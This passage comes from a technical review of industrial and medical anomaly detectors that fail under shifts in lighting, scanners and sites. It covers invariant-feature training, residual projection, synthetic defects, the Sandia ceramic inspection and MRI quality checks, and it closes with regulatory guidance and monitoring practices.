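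None of these are industrial or medical images, and Cohen and colleagues warn that such methods do less well on uncurated data. The methods also need the groups to contain broadly similar objects. Suppose the night shift uses a darker lamp and also applies a thinner coating, still within tolerance. Giving both shifts the same distribution of codes could remove information about coating thickness along with the lighting, and the detector might then miss a part with far too little coating. A factory that has only used one lamp can't use the method for lighting, because it has no second group to compare.

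### Features that match across hospitals

Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, also rely on labelled groups, which they call environments. An environment might be a hospital with its own scanner, staining procedure and patients. They argue that features should be invariant, meaning unaffected by a change of environment, and informative enough to reveal anomalies.

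They illustrate this with points that have three coordinates. In a normal point the first two are equal and lie between 0 and 1, and the third records the environment, which is 0 throughout the training set. The point (1, 2, 0) is an anomaly, while (1, 1, 1) is a normal point from a new environment.

A detector that keeps all three coordinates puts both points at a distance of 1 from the nearest training point, (1, 1, 0), so it can't distinguish the anomaly from the normal point in the new environment. If it keeps only the first coordinate, both points are at a distance of 0 and look normal. If it keeps the first two, the anomaly is still at a distance of 1 and the normal point is at a distance of 0.

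In practice nobody has a list of coordinates to choose from, so Carvalho and colleagues add a penalty to the detector's ordinary training objective:

penalty = Σ MMD(features of normal examples from e, features of normal examples from e′)

The sum runs over all pairs of different environments e and e′. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two sets of examples are by comparing their averages after a mathematical transformation. The simplest version omits the transformation and measures the distance between the average features. If the features of healthy tissue average (0.2, 0.5) in one hospital and (0.6, 0.5) in another, this distance is 0.4, and training reduces it by changing how the network computes the first feature. With the transformation, the penalty also reflects differences in spread and shape.

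The researchers tested the penalty on microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. They trained the detectors on normal tissue from two or three of the hospitals and treated tumours as the anomalies. They also tested the penalty on the waterbird photographs and on artificially altered images. They report that all six types of detector they tried became more robust.

Matching the groups is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. The training set contains only normal examples, so the penalty does not force the detector's features for tumours to be similar across hospitals. Two hospitals whose features match can also both differ from a third.

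The user has to supply normal examples from at least two environments and record where each one came from. As with Red PANDA, the risk is that training also removes useful information. For example, if one hospital's healthy patients are older than another's, training may remove signs of ageing along with differences in staining, which would make a disease that resembles ageing harder to detect.

### Removing the lighting direction after training

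*NFAD*, which Cao and colleagues published in August 2026, needs neither labels nor a second environment. The user supplies a list of harmless alterations, and the method determines how they affect the features. Like RD4AD, it uses a teacher and a student network.

1. Take normal images and alter them without changing the product, for example by varying brightness, contrast, colour temperature or shading, or by filling the background with another colour.
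2. Subtract each patch's original teacher features from its altered ones. The product is the same in both, so the difference shows the effect of the alteration.
3. Find the 16 directions in feature space that account for most of the lighting differences, and 16 more for the background. Together they form V, which covers 32 of the 768 dimensions.
4. For a new image, compute the residual r, the difference between the teacher's features and the student's. Then remove the part of it that lies in V:

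r′ = r − VVᵀr

The last step uses a projection to remove the directions in V from r, and the anomaly score depends on what remains. As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the first coordinate of r responds to brightness and the second to surface shape. V then contains the single direction (1, 0), so removing it sets the first coordinate to zero. The score in this example is the length of the residual.

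| Image | Residual before | Score | Residual after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good part, new lamp | (3, 0) | 3.0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Cracked part, old lamp | (0.5, 2) | 2.1 | (0, 2) | 2.0 |
| Cracked part, new lamp | (3.5, 2) | 4.0 | (0, 2) | 2.0 |
| Discoloured part, old lamp | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | (0, 0) | 0 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the original detector flags all four images, including the good part. After projection it flags only the two cracked parts. Projection removes the false alarm, but it also removes the signal from the discolouration, which moved the features in exactly the same direction as the lamp, and no choice of threshold can recover it.

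Real defects are rarely so one-sided, but tests on aero-engine blades showed that the directions in V overlap heavily with those that separate defective patches from normal ones. Projection still helps because it shrinks defective and normal residuals by similar proportions. On the blades, the ratio between the two changed by about 5% or less. Projection also removes the most from the images that the shift affected most. It removed 52% of the squared length of normal residuals under new backgrounds and 44% under new lighting, compared with 40% when nothing had changed.

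On AeBAD-S, the blade dataset, removing the directions raised the average AUROC from 86.7 to 91.0. The best competing method scored 84.6, so the detector was already ahead before they were removed. On VisA, a dataset of 12 products photographed under constant conditions, the gain was only 0.7 points, from 98.2 to 98.9. The lowest score on the blades, 86.0, was for new camera positions, which makes sense because none of the listed alterations move the camera.

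Projection also helped against some changes that were not on the list. When Cao and colleagues added strong noise to the VisA images, projection raised AUROC from 80.6 to 85.1. They then replaced the teacher with seven other vision models, and AUROC on the blades improved with every one, by 0.3 to 20 points.

The results were less consistent with other detectors. RD4AD improved from 81.1 to 82.8. PatchCore rose from 68.5 to 70.0 with 16 directions per type of alteration but fell to 67.7 with 64. UniAD, which learns many products at once, fell from 56.0 to 51.9. Users would therefore need a test set with real defects to find out whether projection helps their own detector.

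Detection should suffer most for defects that resemble the listed alterations, such as fading, scorching or an uneven coat of paint. Cao and colleagues break down the blade results by imaging condition, not by type of damage, so the averages could hide such a loss. To mark where a defect is, they use a gentler version of the projection that keeps the most localised directions and removes less when the residual is concentrated in a small area. A small stain might survive this version, but the detector uses the full projection to decide whether to flag an image.

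### Artificial defects and their seams

A developer can also teach a detector what to look for by making defects artificially. In *CutPaste*, Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) cut a small rectangle out of a good image, sometimes rotate it or change its colours, and paste it back somewhere else. They train a network to tell the pasted images from the originals. Then they discard the network's verdicts and keep its features f(x), whose mean μ and covariance Σ they estimate from good images. The anomaly score is, up to a constant factor,

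s(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

which is a squared distance from the average good image that gives less weight to directions in which good images vary a lot.

The pasted rectangle usually doesn't match its surroundings, so it leaves a straight, abrupt seam. A network can solve the training task by finding these seams, without learning anything about how the product should look. That would help it detect cracks, which also have sharp edges, but not smooth dents or gradual changes of colour.

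Li and colleagues note that simple image filters could find a blanked-out rectangle, although they report that their network did not rely on this shortcut. They made the task harder by using random colours, and then pieces of real surface. The table gives AUROC on MVTec AD for networks trained from scratch.

| Training task | Average | Carpet | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise how the image is rotated | 73.1 | 29.7 | 60.5 |
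| Find a thin strip of random colour | 85.0 | 92.7 | 74.4 |
| Find a pasted rectangle | 90.9 | 67.9 | 99.9 |
| Find a pasted thin strip | 93.5 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Tell rectangles, strips and good images apart | 95.2 | 93.1 | 99.9 |

Filling thin strips with real surface instead of random colour raised their average score from 85.0 to 93.5, which fits the idea that an odd colour is too easy a clue. Patch shape also mattered, as thin strips gave a far better detector than rectangles on carpet, while rectangles did slightly better on grid. What the network learns therefore depends partly on the artificial defect, and a developer with no real defects to test on would have trouble choosing which kind to use.

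Li and colleagues also plotted the features on a two-dimensional map. Real defects and pasted images hardly overlapped, but both lay apart from the good images. They conclude that the network learned to detect irregularity in general. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) similarly says that such a simple method might easily overfit its artificial task, but that the experiments suggest otherwise. The network could still be relying on edges, since most of the tasks in the table involve them and so do many real defects. A more direct test would be to brighten a patch slightly without moving it, and compare the resulting score with the score when the same brightening fades out gradually. If the sharp-edged patch raises the score much more, the network is responding to the seam.

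Other methods try to weaken or remove the seam. Foreign patch interpolation, from 2020, mixes a patch from another image into the good image and trains a network to estimate the mixing proportion. Poisson image interpolation, from 2021, keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels inside the patch but shifts the brightness so the patch meets its surroundings smoothly. Natural Synthetic Anomalies (NSA), from 2022, uses the same kind of blending.

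For example, in a single row of pixels, the good surface has a brightness of 0.5 everywhere, while the patch comes from a lighter surface with a brightness of 0.8 and a small bump of 0.9 in the middle.

| Method | Pixels in the patch | Jump at the seam |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting | 0.80, 0.80, 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Mixing in equal parts | 0.65, 0.65, 0.70, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Poisson blending | 0.50, 0.50, 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |

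Mixing makes the seam fainter but doesn't remove it. The jump at the seam grows with the mixing proportion, which the network has to estimate. Poisson blending removes the seam and keeps the bump, so the network has to find the bump itself. But it also removes the difference in overall brightness. A patch that was only evenly lighter would be identical to the good surface after blending, so the network would get no training in finding such areas.

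Removing the seam doesn't make artificial defects realistic in other ways. In the engine-blade images, NSA placed most of its defects in the background, which trains the network to look for defects in the wrong part of the image, even if they are perfectly blended.

All these methods rely on the user's guess about what defects look like. The guess is most likely to fail for defects unlike any patch, such as a missing component. Altering training images in ways assumed to be harmless also involves a guess. Reiss and colleagues point out that many methods train a network to treat mirrored or shifted images as equivalent, which would make it hard for the network to detect a part mounted backwards or off-centre.

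### Harmless dirt

Artificial marks can also teach a detector what to ignore. In *HLGFA*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) add dots and stripes to defect-free training images to imitate hairs, stains and dirt, and treat the altered images as normal. Their detector compares features from high- and low-resolution versions of each image and flags regions where the features don't match.

With the added dirt, the detector's image-level AUROC on MVTec AD rose from 96.7 to 97.4. The detector improved more at marking defective pixels. Average precision, which summarises how many of the marked pixels are defective across all thresholds, rose from 57.0 to 65.3 out of 100. MVTec AD wasn't designed to test for harmless dirt, though, so these figures don't directly show how many false alarms the method would prevent in a dirty factory.

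The thin stripe treated as harmless here is much like the thin strip that Li and colleagues used as a defect. The right label depends on the product. A hair on a metal casing may not matter, but a hair in fruit jelly is one of the defects in MVTec AD 2. Zhou and colleagues include cracks among the marks commonly found on defect-free products. A detector trained to ignore cracks could be dangerous for a part that has to hold pressure.

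### Moving the product

*PiCo* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the first method in this section to change how the photograph is taken. A robot turns the product until the camera has a better view, and software then corrects the lighting. The correction treats an image as the product's surface colour multiplied by the light falling on it, estimates the light, and divides it out. If the software treats a broad dark stain as a shadow, it will remove the stain too.

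On M²AD, a dataset of ten kinds of object under 120 combinations of viewpoint and lighting, the system scored an AUROC of 93.7 without moving anything, compared with 90.0 for the best rival. In the robot trial, allowing up to three turns raised accuracy from 68.0% to 98.5%. The trial covered only 50 cases, chosen for difficulties such as glare hiding a scratch, so its result is weak evidence of how accurate the system would be on ordinary products.

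The rule for choosing a view is more worrying because it could turn defects away from the camera. The robot looks for the position with the smallest reconstruction error and accepts a view once the error is below a threshold, but defects also raise the error. Suppose a scratched side has an error of 60, the clean side has an error of 20, and the threshold is 30. The robot would turn the scratch away from the camera and pass the part. Yan and colleagues don't report this happening, and their accuracy figure suggests it was rare in the trial. A safer rule would be to photograph every product from a fixed set of positions under controlled lighting and keep the highest score. The user would then have to specify which sides need inspection, and defects on any other side would stay hidden.

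## Use in factories and hospitals

On a busy production line, even low error rates mean many mistakes. Suppose a line makes 100,000 parts a day, of which 100 are defective. A detector with a false negative rate of 4% misses 4 defective parts a day, and one with a rate of 26% misses 26. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% flags 999 of the 99,900 good parts, and one with a rate of 5% flags 4,995. The two false negative rates are those of D2Neighbors before and after the change of resizing method, and the other numbers are invented.

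### Why missed defects stay hidden

If the line runs three shifts, a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 5% increases the false alarms per shift from 333 to 1,665. Staff have to deal with each one, so they will notice the increase before the shift ends.

A missed defect causes no extra work. If the false negative rate rises from 4% to 26% while the false positive rate stays at 1%, the detector flags 1,073 parts a day instead of 1,095. The daily number of false alarms varies by about 31 either way by chance, so a drop of 22 would not stand out. If the misses come from a general fall in scores, as in the resizing experiment, false alarms will probably fall too, and the factory may think production has improved.

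Spot checks reveal the problem slowly. An inspector who re-examines 500 randomly chosen passed parts a day would find a missed defect about once every 49 days at the lower rate and once every 8 days at the higher one. The inspector could need weeks to be confident that anything had changed. In four weeks at the higher rate, 728 defective parts would leave the factory instead of 112.

How soon anyone finds a missed defect depends on the product. A customer may return a cracked bottle within days, but a part with a hidden crack may work for years before it breaks, and the manufacturer may have to recall everything it made in the same period. In a hospital, a missed tumour may go unnoticed until the patient returns with symptoms and somebody looks at the old scan again.

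### Ceramic parts at Sandia

Missed defects are a particular concern in ceramic components for nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI’s eyes to help with component inspections* (2026) reports that operators at the US laboratory now search finished components for tiny defects through a microscope, a skill that takes one to two years to learn. A planned AI system will also scan the ceramic billets from which the components are made, so that the laboratory can reject a bad billet before doing expensive work on it.

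Operators will look at images of finished components on a screen while software highlights possible defects. They are supposed to check whether each highlighted defect is real and catch any the software misses. The laboratory planned to have the system running by early autumn 2026, but its account includes no error rates.

*Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) draws on an interview with Jesse Adamczyk, the engineer who leads the project. The software compares small patches of an image with patterns it has learned, and Adamczyk mentions PatchCore as an early example of this approach. Buntz also writes that the patterns come from Sandia's defect data, so the system may not be an anomaly detector in the strict sense. Operators see the raw image beside an overlay that marks unusual areas, and they can confirm or override each finding. If neither the operator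 nor the software can identify a finding, the part leaves the line for closer examination.

The goal is to detect over 99% of defects. Adamczyk puts the detection rate of manual inspection in industry at roughly 80%. If the software misses 4% of defects and the operator independently misses 20%, together they miss 0.8%. This assumes that the operator never overrides a correct finding, and that the defects the software misses are no harder for a person to see than the rest. Faint cracks are probably hard for both. If the operator overlooks everything the software missed, the combined miss rate stays at 4%.

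To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the goal of missing fewer than 1% of defects, the laboratory would need to test it on about 300 defects with no misses. Some kinds, such as discoloration or inclusions, appear in at most one part in a thousand, so collecting 300 real examples would take at least 300,000 parts. Adamczyk's team therefore makes some test defects by hitting parts with a hammer or marking them. A hammer probably makes fairly realistic cracks, but a mark on the surface may look quite different from foreign material trapped in the ceramic.

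The software also sorts the findings by anomaly score, so an operator can reject a bad part after checking only the first finding. This saves time on defective parts, but a good part still needs a complete check before it passes. A defect with a low score appears at the bottom of the list, where a tired operator is least likely to see it.

### Checking MRI scans before radiotherapy

Hospitals increasingly use software to plan radiotherapy, and an unusual scan can disrupt every later step. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose metal hip implant left a large dark area on the MRI scan. Clinically approved software then turned the scan into an artificial CT image with bone missing and soft tissue added. The software isn't intended for patients with hip implants,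 but nothing in the image data stopped it from producing the CT image.

Kadhim and colleagues built an anomaly detector to flag such scans before planning begins. They trained it on pelvic scans of 384 prostate cancer patients, all from one scanner in Lund, Sweden, and trained a separate version on brain scans.

The detector first turns each slice of a scan into a grid of codes. A second network hides some codes and predicts them from the others. If it gives the actual code a probability of p, the surprise is −log p, so a code with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7 and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. The detector also builds a "healed" image from the predicted codes and compares it with the scan. Each of these two steps marks the pixels that exceed a threshold, and the anomaly score is the total number of marked pixels.

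| Test set | Anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pelvis, simulated noise, motion and similar artefacts | 242 | 0.97 |
| Pelvis, real anomalies | 36 | 0.95 |
| Brain, from the public fastMRI+ collection | 255 | 0.81 |

Many of the real pelvic anomalies are confounded in the same way as tests that draw on several hospitals. Kadhim and colleagues acknowledge that acquisition differed in all 14 scans with a cropped field of view, all four with a brachytherapy applicator (a device that holds a radiation source inside the body) and four of the eight with hip implants. This difference is not necessarily a spurious cue, because a quality checker should perhaps flag an unusual protocol anyway. But we can't tell from these scans whether the detector would notice an applicator on a scan made in the usual way.

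Five patients had hydrogel spacers, which are gels that doctors inject to move the rectum away from the radiation. These patients provide a cleaner test because their scans come from the same collection as the normal ones. The detector missed all five. The scans of the other four hip implants also used the normal protocol, but metal wipes out the signal over a large area, which makes the implants easy to detect.

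Kadhim and colleagues report that the detector caught 90.9% of the real pelvic anomalies at a false positive rate of 5%. This is hard to reconcile with the spacers, since a detector that missed five of the 36 anomalies could catch at most 86%. They also chose the threshold using the test results, so one chosen in advance might do worse. The test had only 49 normal patients, so 5% is two or three scans. At that rate, a department that scans 20 patients a day would have about one false alarm a day, which seems manageable.

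For the brain scans, Kadhim and colleagues compared the healed image with the detector's reconstruction instead of the original scan, to reduce the effect of noise from different scanners. The pelvic version, by contrast, is supposed to detect noise. They also used a radiologist's annotations to pick the slice where each abnormality was largest. They acknowledge that this may make the 0.81 optimistic, because a hospital would have to search the whole scan without knowing where the abnormality was.

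A high AUROC doesn't establish that the checker makes radiotherapy safer. Kadhim and colleagues did not test whether scans with high scores lead to planning errors, or whether the scans the checker passes give reliable plans. The planning software might handle some unusual scans well and still make errors on ordinary-looking ones. They cite earlier work on prostate MRI by Liu and colleagues (2022), which did find that a cancer detection network performed worse on scans with higher uncertainty scores.

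### Do overlays help reviewers?

If people review only flagged parts, they can't catch defects the detector missed, and they can add to the misses by clearing parts that are defective. On the production line above, a detector with a false negative rate of 4% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 96 defective parts and 999 good ones, so about one flag in 11 is correct. A reviewer who wrongly clears 10% of the flagged defective parts would let through about 10, on top of the 4 that the detector missed.

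A misleading overlay could make such mistakes more likely. A reviewer checking the open zippers from the 2020 study who looked only at the highlighted edge of the fabric would find nothing wrong there and might pass a zipper that the detector had correctly flagged. Showing the raw image beside the overlay, as Sandia does, gives the reviewer a chance to see the opening.

Experiments with people give mixed evidence. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, heatmaps did not lead participants to reject classifiers that relied on a spurious cue. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions a randomised trial of software meant to help doctors find polyps during bowel examinations. In community practice, the software did not improve the detection of adenomas, the polyps that matter clinically, and it led to more irrelevant findings and longer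 procedures.

Neither study tested overlays from an anomaly detector. A factory could do so by asking operators to judge the same parts with and without the overlay, some weeks apart. The parts should include some with defects that the detector missed and some where it highlighted the wrong place, because those show whether operators look beyond the highlighted area.

Reviewers who check outputs one at a time can also miss a pattern. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used AI to rate the risk of manufacturing incidents from written reports. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of ratings by site, it found that a packaging site never got a high rating, although some of its incidents deserved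 one. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and its ratings depended on words such as "sterile", which rarely appeared in the packaging site's reports.

### Failures in real use

In Bhandari's case, a spurious cue caused a failure in the field, but the model was a text classifier, and the account comes from one consultant who doesn't name the client. None of the experiments on anomaly detectors described so far followed a detector in daily use, so they can't show how often such failures happen in factories or hospitals. Recall notices and device incident reports might contain examples.

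Reinke and colleagues list better-known failures, but these don't fill this gap. IBM's Watson for Oncology was validated on a narrow set of cases from one institution. The Epic Sepsis Model performed much worse when outsiders tested it. Google Health's system for detecting diabetic eye disease did well on stored images but was less useful in clinics, partly because of how staff took the pictures. Reinke and colleagues don't present any of these systems as anomaly detectors, and they blame the failures on weak validation in general, without tracing them to particular features.

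Even if a spurious cue did cause a recall, the investigation might not identify it. Suppose a customer returns a cracked part that the detector passed. On the production line above, the detector would pass 4 defective parts a day even at the lower false negative rate. If the resizing method changed and the rate rose to 26%, it would pass 26 a day, about 22 of them because of the change. The returned part could be one of those 22 or one that the detector would have passed anyway.

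The investigator would need the original photograph and both versions of the resizing software to find the cause. If the part scores above the threshold with the old version and below it with the new one, the change explains the miss. A factory that stores only the resized image, or only the verdict, can't run this comparison. A changed lamp is harder to investigate because the part would have to be photographed again under the old lighting, and the crack may have grown since. An incident report may record only that the part was cracked and had passed inspection.

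When a detector misses disease in a scan, the hospital can't recreate that scan later because the patient's disease will have progressed. If the hospital replaced its scanner, changed the protocol and updated the software in the same month, the stored scan can only help to test the software.

### What regulators ask about features

The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) addresses spurious cues quite directly in *Annex 22* (2025), its draft guidance on AI in the manufacture of medicines. PIC/S and the European Commission consulted on the draft together. Under the draft, manufacturers using AI for critical purposes should record, for example with heatmaps, which features of the test data contributed to a decision such as rejecting a product. Somebody should then review those features before approving the test results, to check that the model is "making decisions based on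 relevant and appropriate features".

Such a review would probably raise questions about a heatmap that highlights the edge of a zipper instead of the opening. It could easily miss the fine noise in the resizing experiment. Other parts of the draft deal with that kind of problem better. They ask manufacturers to

- specify in advance how they process the test data, and explain why this matches real use
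- test subgroups, such as different sites, equipment and types of defect, with enough examples in each
- consider a new test after any change to the model, the system or the process, including the objects the model inspects
- monitor performance for changes such as deteriorating lighting, and monitor the input data for drift

Under the draft, the model should also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a manufacturer would have to measure how many defects its human inspectors miss. A manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision should also monitor that person's performance.

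The draft covers only models that stop learning before use, which would presumably include a detector with a fixed memory bank. It would not cover a detector that kept adding new images to its bank during production, and it says manufacturers should not use such models in critical applications.

The annex is not in force. The European Medicines Agency received about 1,300 comments on it, and in February EMA (2026) expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, which announces a workshop in June and July 2026, states that the agency was still considering the consultation results. The workshop was mainly about whether to allow generative AI, which the 2025 draft excludes from critical uses. According to Pharmaceutical Online, the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, so its wording may change.

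For medical devices in the United States, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is also a draft, marked as non-binding and not for implementation. FDA has put a final version on its B-list of planned guidance, but final FDA guidance is also only a recommendation. The agency has finished a related document, issued in August 2025 according to the National Law Review, on how manufacturers can plan changes to AI devices in advance. A manufacturer might use such a plan to specify how it will recalibrate a detector for a new scanner.

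FDA's manufacturing regulations, by contrast, are binding, and the agency has already applied them to AI. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes a warning letter sent in April 2026 to a drug company that had used AI to write specifications and procedures without adequate review. FDA told the company that an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output from an AI agent. The letter concerned documents and did not specify how thorough a review has to be. If the requirement were applied literally to the production line above, someone would have to clear 100,000 verdicts a day. The requirement also does not restrict which features a model may use, so a company could meet it with a detector that relies on a spurious cue.

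### Checks before and after release

No single check covers all the ways a detector can fail. We suggest the order in the table, which starts with checks that need only stored data, continues with checks that need new recordings, and ends with checks on the detector in use.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule on the same test set | A test too easy to count as evidence | How the detector reaches its verdicts |
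| Error rates by camera, scanner, site and type of defect | Groups with many misses or false alarms | Differences between groups that nobody recorded, or their cause |
| Heatmap against mask | High scores from visible areas away from the defect | Cues inside the defect or spread thinly over the image |
| Resizing test on the same images | Misses or false alarms after a software change | Effects of a new lamp or camera |
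| Same parts under different lamps and camera positions | Sensitivity to those changes, and whether a new threshold would help | Effects of changes that nobody tried |
| Trial alongside the existing inspection | Error rates under real conditions | Defects that both inspections miss |
| Reference parts at every shift | A change in lighting, camera or software, including one that lowers scores | Kinds of defect missing from the reference set |
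| Average score and share of flagged parts | A sudden shift in either direction | Whether the images or the products changed |
| Random re-examination of passed parts | Misses of any kind that a person can see | A small rise in misses, except after a long time |

Published shift benchmarks can help a factory decide which detector to try. The factory still has to photograph its own products, because results on engine blades or fruit jelly may not apply to them.

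Reference parts are probably the most useful check after release. Suppose the factory keeps 50 defective parts and photographs them again at the start of every shift. At a false negative rate of 4% the detector would miss about 2, and at 26% about 13, so one round would expose a problem that spot checks might take weeks to find. Because the parts stay the same, the factory can also compare each part's score with its earlier scores and see a decline before any score falls below the threshold. The set should include the faintest defects the factory needs to catch, because a deep crack may score well above the threshold even after the lamp fails.

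Running stored photographs of the parts through the detector is cheaper, but it tests only the software. A hospital can't rescan patients with known diseases whenever it wants to test a scanner. It can scan a phantom, an artificial test object, to look for changes in noise or brightness, but this won't show whether the detector still finds tumours. To check that, the hospital needs a second reader to review a random sample of passed scans without knowing the detector's result.

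### When to recalibrate

A factory should run the reference parts and a batch of confirmed good ones after any change to the lamp, camera, lens, resizing software or product design. It should also run them when a spot check or a customer finds a missed defect, or when the average score or the share of flagged parts moves outside its usual range, even if the move looks like an improvement. A hospital should run equivalent checks after introducing a new scanner, protocol or software version.

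If the results show that the detector still ranks defective parts above good ones as well as before, the factory only needs to recalibrate it with a new threshold. Otherwise the factory will have to restore the old conditions or rebuild the detector with new images, and rely on manual inspection until that is done.

The factory also has to decide what to do with the parts that have passed since the last successful reference check, all of which are suspect. With a check every eight-hour shift, that is at most about 33,000 parts, but with a weekly check it could be 700,000. If the factory has kept the photographs, it can score them again with the repaired detector and pull only the parts whose scores now exceed the threshold.

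Automatic recalibration can hide a real fault. Suppose the software adjusts the threshold every day so that the detector flags 1.1% of parts, about the usual share. One day a machine breaks and cracks 3,000 of that day's 100,000 parts. The detector flags only 1,100, so at least 1,900 cracked parts pass, and the share of flagged parts looks normal. The factory should therefore set the threshold using only parts that people have confirmed as good.
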